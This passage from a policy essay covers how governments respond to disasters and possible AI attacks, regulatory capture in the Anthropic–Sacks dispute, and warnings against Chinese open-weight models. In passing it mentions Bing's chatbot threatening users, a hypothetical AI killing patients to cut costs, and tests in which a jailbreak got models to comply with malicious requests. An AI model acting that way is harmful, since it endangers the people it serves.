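With B − b at 30 and c at 1, the official acts once q passes 1/30, or about 3.3%. After a first incident, the blame for inaction doubles because nobody can still claim surprise, and the political penalty for acting, c, halves because opponents are quieter. The threshold drops to about 0.8%. An official who puts the chance at 2% would have waited before the incident but now acts, despite having learned nothing new about the danger.

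The rule has the same form as the break-even test for protective measures, but it leaves out the public's losses and expenses. In the earlier illustration, a $2 billion preparedness programme was worth buying if the annual chance of a trillion-dollar attack exceeded 1%. In a quiet year, the official thinks the chance is 2% but still waits, so a worthwhile programme goes unfunded. After an incident, the same official could back the $100 billion restriction, which needed a 50% chance to justify it, while still believing that the chance is 2%. The model therefore predicts too little action before a disaster and too much afterwards. The excess is most likely when the people who bear the costs are too scattered to make political trouble, because c then stays low however large the total cost is.

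Officials also have reason to prefer measures that people can see. Suppose the chance of an attack (q) is 10%, and the blame for one is 40 if the official has taken no visible measure (B) and 10 if they have (b). A quiet technical measure that halves the chance of an attack lowers the official's expected blame from 4 to 2. A well-publicised measure that doesn't change the chance of an attack lowers it from 4 to 1, so an official trying to minimise blame would choose the measure that doesn't work.

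The model's weak point is its assumption that blame reaches the official. Weaver lists ways to avoid blame without solving anything, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else and joining whichever side is winning. In the table's last row, the official can blame someone else and so waits even at a perceived chance of 10%. After an AI attack, the obvious targets for blame would be the attacker and the company that built the AI model. People who say that leaders "will be blamed" for inaction are assuming that the public will hold the government responsible, and not just the attacker and the company.

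### What voters reward

In the best-known test of these incentives, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes for 3,141 US counties and similar units in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The study tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more in the previous three years on relief (help after a disaster) or on preparedness, such as flood control. It compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings in each election.

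Voters rewarded the incumbent party for disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost around $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

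The $15 is an average over projects that officials chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return somewhat less. Relief also flowed disproportionately to counties that already favoured the president's party, although their calculation accounts for earlier votes. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for clearing debris. This suggests they were responding to cheques they had received, and it leaves open what they thought about prevention.

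A government can overreact to one threat while neglecting another. Healy and Malhotra also found that spending on natural disaster preparedness, excluding grants to fire services, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because the government had turned its attention to terrorism after September 11. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

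Later surveys suggest that voters do care about prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% said prevention should come first and 20% said relief should. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. People can be more generous in surveys than at the polls, so the paper also examines real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all referendums put to them by state legislatures over a similar period. There were only 11 disaster prevention referendums, too few to prove much, but the results show no sign of hostility to prevention.

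These results fit with Healy and Malhotra's if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Every survey respondent learned what the governor had spent, but in an ordinary election hardly anyone knows about a new flood barrier upstream. Officials may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention.

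Living through a disaster may change minds less than the theory of focusing events suggests. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people affected by a disaster were no more willing than others to invest in preparedness. Information about what a measure cost and how much damage it would prevent did affect respondents' willingness. If this holds for AI, an attack might increase the pressure on officials without making the public more supportive of preparation. A government that explained its drills and stockpiles might also get some credit for them before an attack, which would weaken the model's prediction of too little action.

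### Quick laws, stalled laws and powers that remain

The USA Patriot Act is the standard example of fast action. George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and only one senator had voted against it. The act made it easier for federal agencies to monitor communications, obtain business records and share intelligence with the police. Congress could move so fast partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of these powers for years and the proposals already existed, as Kingdon's account would predict.

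One section of the Patriot Act became the legal basis for collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of the collection only in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Other responses to September 11 look much better. Reinforced cockpit doors, for example, were cheap and dealt directly with how the hijackers had taken control. The rush to act left legislators little time to tell good measures from bad ones.

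American school shootings usually draw intense attention but lead to little federal legislation. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a Senate proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Some states tightened their laws, but Congress passed no major gun law until 2022, after another school massacre. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on highly divisive issues each side tries to fill the debate with its own account of the problem, leaving no room for the other's. Senators' efforts to avoid blame can also stop legislation, because a senator whose voters oppose gun control faces more blame for supporting a bill than for blocking it.

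When governments do act, they may not give the new powers back. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a "ratchet", expanding in each war or depression and then shrinking when the emergency ended, but not to the size it would otherwise have been. Officials and the groups that benefit from a programme defend it, courts uphold new precedents, and the public gets used to a larger state. For instance, Congress gave the president control over foreign financial dealings in the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt cited that wartime law when he closed the country's banks in 1933. Employers still withhold income tax from American wages, a practice that became widespread in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

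Governments sometimes reverse emergency measures. Congress ended wartime rationing and most price controls soon after 1945, and federal spending fell from more than 40% of the economy in 1944 to around 12% in 1948, not far above its pre-war share. The Patriot Act's history is mixed. Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and the provision behind it lapsed in 2020, almost 19 years after the emergency. The expiry dates gave Congress chances to reconsider, but for a long time it mostly voted to keep the powers. An emergency power to shut down AI models could likewise remain in law long after the attack that prompted it, and be used for purposes that nobody mentioned at the time.

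### The argument over AI warning shots

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk expect, or even hope for, a warning shot. They reason that the danger is too abstract to move most politicians, and that a smaller disaster would make it concrete while there was still time to act. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives this reasoning some support. It harmed nobody, but within a year it had helped bring about open letters, new government AI safety institutes and an international summit, though no binding treaty followed.

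Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, wants strict regulation but thinks this hope is a mistake. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on a different story, and the next such event seems less shocking. Elmore expects "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy" by default. In Elmore's view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

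The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, goes further and says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users. Someone already worried about AI could see this as an early sign of dangerous behaviour, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and later a joke. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators find a string of near misses that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad came of them.

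Gwern's argument is strong for near misses but weaker for attacks that kill people or shut down services, because nobody can dismiss those. Elmore's point about confusion also needs some adjusting for misuse, because an attacker may boast about the attack and the police will look for a culprit, so the public may learn fairly soon that it was deliberate. The dispute would then be about whether AI mattered. A developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a search engine and more patience, and it might be right. To settle this, officials would need records of how the attacker had used the model. The developer of a closed model may have them, but there may be none for an open-weight model running on a private computer.

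An incident could also lead governments to speed up AI development. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans took it as proof that they were falling behind. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. If a government believed that a hostile state had carried out an AI-assisted attack, many of its advisers would surely call for it to build better AI. Officials would still protect themselves from blame by acting visibly, as the model predicts, but they would do so by increasing the research budget.

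### When shocks have led to international agreements

People who hope a warning shot would push governments to act on AI often cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on assistance. The fallout had crossed many borders, and governments could trace it to a single reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member.

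The Three Mile Island accident, seven years before Chernobyl, produced no treaty because the harm stayed in the United States and American regulators could fix the faults themselves. It led the American nuclear industry to set up a body to inspect its own plants, and after Chernobyl that body became a model for a worldwide association of operators. Fukushima in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The notification and assistance conventions already existed by then, so the gap in international rules was less obvious.

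Most of the work behind the treaty to protect the ozone layer came before the shock that is sometimes credited for it. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations body was ready to host negotiations and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. Governments agreed on the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. After COVID-19, by contrast, countries disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States.

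Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of history to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They think binding international rules for the most advanced AI are nearly impossible at present, because the United States doesn't want to constrain its industry and China won't accept outside inspection of its models. A crisis could change that by making inaction too damaging. They don't wish for one, and they acknowledge that past crises have produced governance "of some kind" more reliably than good governance.

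In their view, four factors decide how well governments respond: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' incentives are aligned. Their example of a successful response is the one to the 2007–08 financial crisis. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks already had emergency powers. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, and new international rules on bank capital followed. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the rules.

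They therefore want governments to prepare before a crisis, for example by giving AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to one, setting up back-channels between rival countries and drafting agreements in advance. The advice seems sound even if a crisis is less likely to bring a treaty than they hope. Their evidence can't show how likely that is, because they chose three crises that all provoked large responses and should also have counted those that governments forgot. Countries can also reach agreements without a disaster, as they did in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica and in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

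The financial crisis is also a poor guide to misuse because it hurt the major powers together and none of them had caused it on purpose, whereas an attack has a victim and a culprit, who may be a state or have a state's protection. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, another of the Chatham House cases, is a closer parallel. Malicious software locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with strengthening national cyber agencies and clarifying what behaviour states consider unacceptable. It did not produce a binding treaty. The US government took seven months to formally blame North Korea, whereas Congress had passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks.

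### Which conditions decide the outcome

The amount of harm a disaster causes is a poor predictor of how governments respond. The Three Mile Island accident changed the nuclear industry, even though it wrecked a reactor without measurably harming public health. Federal gun law did not change after the Sandy Hook school shooting, which horrified the country. A catastrophe on the scale of September 11 would almost certainly bring some response, but below that level other conditions seem to matter more.

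Whether a country acts probably depends most on whether the issue already divides its political parties. If it does, officials can satisfy their own voters by blocking the other side, and more attention only hardens the division. If it doesn't, the speed and content of the response depend on which proposals are ready and whether people accept an explanation of the attack before their attention moves on. A proposal that is ready will have an advantage over a better one that still needs a year's work. A treaty also requires the major powers to believe they face the same danger, and an attack that one of them blames on another would make them less likely to believe this.

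After a serious AI attack, most leaders would want to be seen doing something, so the prediction that a major incident will force governments to act is partly right. But what they did would depend heavily on whom the public blamed. If people blamed a criminal gang, governments could respond with more policing and leave AI companies alone. If people were angry at a developer, testing rules, liability or licences would become more likely. If they suspected a foreign state, the most likely results would be export controls and a faster race to build more capable models.

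## The case that precaution serves economic competition

Any rules governments adopt after an AI attack will burden some companies and countries more than others. Those with the least to lose have a reason to ask for rules early and to describe the danger in the strongest terms. Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Their work explains how precaution can be profitable, and why motives are hard to read, because people who want a rule for their own benefit often ask for the same thing as people who want to protect the public.

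### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it mainly for their own benefit. A government can do things that no company can do alone, such as keep out new competitors or suppress a substitute product. Stigler pointed out that the regulator of American airlines had not admitted any new major carrier since 1938. Industries can win such favours because they follow regulation more closely than the public does. If a rule moves $1 from each of 100 million consumers to ten firms, hardly any consumer will read a bill to save $1, but each firm gains $10 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists.

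Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leading firm's cost for each unit it sells and $3 to its rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices by $3, the leader can too, and it earns $2 more on each unit it still sells. It gains overall unless the higher price drives away too many customers. Raising rivals' costs is safer than trying to ruin them by cutting prices, because the leader doesn't have to lose money first and can profit even if the rivals stay in business.

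A cost that is the same for every firm can have a similar effect. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million, which few small firms could survive. If 20 such firms close, their customers have $1 billion a year to spend elsewhere. If the large firm keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs to win only 4% of that business, or $40 million, to cover its compliance costs. If it wins 10%, it gains $30 million a year after those costs, even though it can truthfully say that the law raises its expenses.

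The result depends on whether the large firm can win those customers. If they wanted cheap, specialised models that the firm doesn't sell, it might win none of them and lose $20 million. A fixed cost is therefore most suspicious where large and small firms sell similar products.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 the coalition that often gets such rules passed. In parts of the United States, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also profited the bootleggers.

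American air pollution law had followed this pattern a few years earlier. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power plants had to install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned coal that contained little sulphur. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) how environmental groups and the producers of high-sulphur eastern coal came to support the same rule. The environmentalists were right that sulphur pollution was harmful, but power plants could often have cut it more cheaply by burning low-sulphur western coal. The coal producers' stake in the rule didn't disprove the danger, but it was a good reason to look closely at how the rule worked.

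### How trade law handles the same suspicion

A country that bans a foreign food as unsafe may be protecting its consumers' health or its farmers' incomes, and it will cite health either way. The World Trade Organization (WTO) addresses this through an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that took effect in 1995. The agreement lets each government decide how much risk to accept, but restrictions must be based on a risk assessment and may not limit trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. Governments also may not treat similar risks very differently if doing so is a disguised restriction on trade.

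The agreement does allow precaution. When there is too little scientific evidence for a proper assessment, a government can adopt a provisional measure based on what it knows. It must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. This is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle.

The most famous test was a dispute over beef. From 1989 the European Community, the forerunner of today's European Union, banned imports of meat from cattle raised with growth hormones, which many American ranchers used. Its own farmers had to follow the same rule. The United States and Canada complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled against Europe for not basing the ban on a risk assessment. Europe had cited studies that linked the hormones to cancer in general, but they didn't examine residues in meat from cattle given the hormones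 for growth. The tribunal accepted that a government can act without certainty or a numerical estimate of the risk, and can rely on a respected minority of scientists, but it held that a merely theoretical possibility of harm, which science can never rule out, is not enough.

The same ruling cleared Europe of disguised protectionism, though Europe lost the case. A lower panel had inferred that Europe's real aim was to shield its beef producers, but the Appellate Body rejected that inference, citing Europeans' genuine anxiety about hormones.

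The ruling left open whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law. It also left open whether a provisional ban would have been lawful, because Europe had not defended its ban as provisional. Europe kept the ban and put up with American retaliation, which WTO arbitrators limited to $116.8 million a year. In 2003 Europe made the ban provisional for five of the six hormones. When the dispute returned to the Appellate Body in 2008, it faulted how a panel had chosen its experts and did not decide whether the new ban was legal. The two sides later settled, with Europe agreeing to let in more hormone-free beef.

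The United States, Canada and Argentina brought the case on genetically modified crops against Europe in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had run an undeclared moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, which caused "undue delay". It also ruled against six European countries that had banned products the European Community had already approved. Those countries pleaded scientific uncertainty, but the panel found that the evidence was sufficient because Europe's own scientific committees had already assessed the products, so the allowance for provisional measures did not apply. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether a government may require approval before sale. Its finding on delay is relevant to AI because officials who neither approve nor refuse a product can keep it off the market as effectively as a ban.

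The separate exception for national security is much looser. Under the WTO's main agreement on goods, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in an international emergency, without a risk assessment. In 2019 a panel ruled in a case brought by Ukraine against Russia that tribunals can check whether an emergency exists and whether the government is acting in good faith. Russia won the case. In 2022 another panel found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify, because there was no emergency. The United States, which denies that any tribunal can review its security decisions, appealed to the Appellate Body. It had already blocked appointments to that body until no members remained, so nobody can hear the appeal and the ruling does not bind the United States.

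A government that wants to protect an industry is therefore better off calling a product a security threat than a health risk. The food agreement doesn't cover software anyway, and it is unclear whether a downloadable AI model counts as a good or a service. Trade law provides sensible questions for disputes over AI, but it probably can't force a powerful country to answer them.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the November plan

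In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic sold to many startups and had backed a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the illustration above, a similar exemption would spare all 20 small firms, and the large firm would pay to comply without gaining any customers.

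The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Saunders recounts in *AIPolitics 29* (2026) that Sacks told Amodei to go ahead, since Anthropic was the frontier, and to stop pretending he needed anyone's permission. Sacks also told CBS News that he thought the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

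The usual answer to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei making this point: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Someone sincerely worried about a race would reason this way, but so would the members of a cartel, because competitors who agree to hold back production risk breaking antitrust law, and a legal mandate would remove that risk.

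In October 2026 a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked, and it gave Sacks a better argument. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher. Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The cost of reaching the draft's threshold supports him. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 7 million hours to complete 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, the training run costs roughly $14 million, which many startups can raise, and the price will fall as chips improve.

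Safety campaigners had the opposite objection to the same draft, that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stigler would have expected a leading firm to write roughly this kind of rule, which covers firms well below the leaders but rarely stops the leaders themselves. A practical lobbyist might also write it to get any bill through a reluctant Congress.

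Amodei published a fuller plan on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he set out five principles for a law on frontier AI, and Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes most of the details:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
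- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank examiners do.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

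Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. His objection applies to the assessments, tests and evaluators, but only if the law covers small custom models. Amodei's plan is for frontier models, and most custom models are not frontier models. The difficult case is a small business that adapts a powerful open-weight model, because a badly drafted law could make the business responsible for testing the entire model.

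The waiting period and the capability limits are harder to explain as capture, because they restrict the leading company first. If slower progress cost the $20 billion firm just 1% of a year's revenue, it would lose $200 million, ten times its audit bill, while companies behind it lost nothing and caught up. But those companies would face the same limits when they reached the frontier, so the rules might also stop anyone from overtaking the leaders. And if Anthropic could meet the safety conditions more cheaply than its rivals, it would be in the position that Salop and Scheffman described.

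Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally ask for a single national rule and a shield against liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points and adds that liability is not enough on its own. Sacks would rely on liability and market pressure.

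Anthropic also accepted some limits before any law required them. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Economists sometimes use share prices to judge who gains from a regulation, but this rise is weak evidence of capture, since investors may have liked something else or doubted that Congress would act.

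Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term. Regulatory capture also requires a cooperative government, but the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, shares some of Sacks's suspicion but wants a different remedy. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the industry can't restrain itself, and that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Sacks concludes from the leaders' self-interest that there should be fewer rules, but if the danger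 is real, Karpf's conclusion that somebody else should write and enforce the rules seems the better inference.

### The warnings against Chinese models

The dispute between countries became acute in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model roughly as good as the best public models of early 2026. American companies already had reason to worry about the competition. *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street, describes another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that by August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

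Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had just joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, responded to Kimi K3 in posts on X. He praised the model but called open weights "inherently decelerationist", because he thought free models would discourage investment in better ones. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026) quotes him as writing that there was no need to ban open source: "You just need to direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD." FUD is fear, uncertainty and doubt, and soft law is guidance and warnings that don't formally bind anyone. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI战略未来主管批Kimi K3开源*, Ball also wrote that no evidence was needed. In its account, the Federal Reserve and other agencies could just warn that Chinese models might contain backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let an outsider in.

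Ball says he was predicting what the government would do, but the technology entrepreneur Will Manidis read the post as a proposal for hidden protectionism. The phrase "you just need to" could fit either reading, because people use it both to give advice and to describe someone else's reasoning. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) supports Ball's account, summarising the passage as a guess that the administration would eventually realise it didn't need a ban. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) also treats the passage as a prediction, although it is very critical of Ball. By contrast, the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who tried to put Ball's economic argument in its best form, said he disagreed with Ball's "prescription".

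The passage is probably better read as a prediction. But officials can also learn a method from a prediction, and Ball's new employer would profit if they used it.

The method would work on any company that fears its regulator. Suppose a bank could save $800,000 a year by switching to a Chinese model, but would have to spend $20 million to replace the model and answer to regulators if they later objected. The switch makes sense only if the annual chance of an objection is below 4%. A warning that raises the bank's estimate from 1% to 5% is enough to stop the switch, although no agency has banned anything or shown that the model is unsafe. A court or trade tribunal would also have very little to review.

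The Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department had already restricted staff use of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. In January of that year the Commerce Department put Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, on its Entity List, which limits what American firms can export to it. That autumn a federal testing centre reported that when it used a common trick for evading safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

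The pressure increased after Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by distilling one of Anthropic's, which means training it on the other model's outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had reached restricted American chips through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Axios, as summarised by The AI Daily Brief, reported that officials were considering an order on liability for companies that host Chinese models. One of its sources said that enough regulatory uncertainty could have the same effect as a ban. Sacks opposed this as firmly as he had opposed Anthropic. He called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable and said that several agencies had blocked Chinese AI without much justification.

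No measure now in force stops an American company from downloading a Chinese model. Stout explains that an Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed company, not downloads from it, and that export rules generally don't cover freely published software. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Limits on services and transactions would have a better chance in court.

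Stout would treat the economic complaint as an ordinary trade case. If Chinese companies sell below cost with state support and damage American industry, the government could bring evidence of dumping. Stout doubts that such a case would succeed, because a company that gives its model away has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover its losses. But that test comes from competition law, and anti-dumping rules don't require proof that the seller will recover its losses. They do require evidence of unfairly low prices and of injury, while the government can issue a vague security warning without either. For the complaint about copying, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security recommends the International Trade Commission, an American agency that hears claims of intellectual property theft, and calls using security powers for that purpose a clear abuse.

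Chinese state media present the affair as protectionism. Gao and Huang's article in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, says that Washington wants a "chilling effect" because a formal ban would be too hard to enforce. It quotes Ball's lines as a recommended strategy and leaves out that he called them a prediction. It also describes outside security tests of Chinese models as a typical tactic, and on that view no bad result could count against a model. *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), an opinion article in the government newspaper China Daily, accuses Amodei of protecting a "closed-source monopoly business model" and says that Washington has no public evidence that Chinese firms illegally took model weights or data. However, Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest more than 16 million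 exchanges with its models. That is a company's allegation about its competitors, and it concerns the models' outputs, not their weights.

China has used security warnings in much the same way. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia over supposed backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia denied that the backdoors existed. China was trying to build its own chip industry at the time.

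### When a self-interested advocate is right

A rule can be good even if someone profits from it. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, supported international limits on them in 1986 because it hoped to sell substitutes, but the chemicals were still a real danger to the ozone layer.

Self-interest makes testimony less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and a company that would gain from regulation calls for it. If the official believes the company would do so 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not, the estimate should rise to only about 27%. If the call instead comes from a company that would lose money from regulation, and would speak up 50% of the time if the danger were serious but only 5% if it were not, the estimate should rise to about 71%. A regulator who distrusts Anthropic should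 therefore look for evidence from people with no commercial interest in the outcome, but has no reason to lower the estimate of the danger.

Unequal effects don't prove bad faith either. Because nobody can recall published weights, any serious rule against misuse will probably fall harder on open-weight developers and help their closed competitors. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and was the only one of the three leading American laboratories not to sign an industry letter defending them. This shows where Anthropic's interest lies, but it doesn't make published weights any easier to recall.

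The opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia organised that letter, and it sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in startups. Governments can also use lax rules to compete. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a pause on AI development and warned about China. If the government lets an American firm skip $20 million of safety tests, and this helps the firm beat a foreign rival but adds $50 million to the expected harm to other people, the government has in effect subsidised the firm at their expense. Trade law does little to prevent this, because it mostly restricts countries that regulate too much.

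### What separates protection from protectionism

The most useful evidence is how a government treats an equally dangerous product from home. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Australia, which had banned fresh Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases but let in bait fish and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk. AI rules can be compared in the same way. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't care where a model comes from, so a ban on Chinese open-weight models that spared equally capable American or French ones would do little against misuse. Nationality matters more for backdoors, because the Chinese government could order a company to insert one. Even then, officials would need to decide how to treat a Chinese model that an American startup has modified and runs on its own computers, a case the Atlantic Council raises.

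It also matters whether officials publish evidence that could prove them wrong. The federal evaluation of DeepSeek compared Chinese and American models on the same requests, so other researchers can repeat the test and Chinese developers can fix the fault. By the standard of the food agreement, it looks like the start of a risk assessment. A warning that a model "might" have a backdoor, with no test behind it and no date for review, gives them no result to check and no specific fault to fix. By the same standard, it looks like the European moratorium on modified crops.

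Exemptions can reveal motives too. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain restricted chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Paying the government doesn't make the chips less useful to a foreign army, so the deal made it harder to believe that security was the only reason for the restriction.

The best test of a company is what it supports when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's support for a revenue exemption in California and for continued liability counts in its favour, but the low threshold in its leaked bill does not. It could give stronger evidence by adopting the full 60-day wait before its rivals had to, or by supporting a threshold high enough to spare every startup Sacks worries about. If it resisted both, the charge of regulatory capture would be much more convincing, though the danger from misuse would not change.

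## How much harm AI misuse can plausibly do

People who want governments to plan for the worst usually have in mind an engineered disease or a cyberattack that shuts down essential services. Nobody has publicly reported a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI help, so researchers rely on experiments and developers' own tests to assess the biological threat. Criminals and spies already use AI in cyberattacks, and investigators can count the victims, but the damage so far has been far from catastrophic.

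### A laboratory trial with beginners

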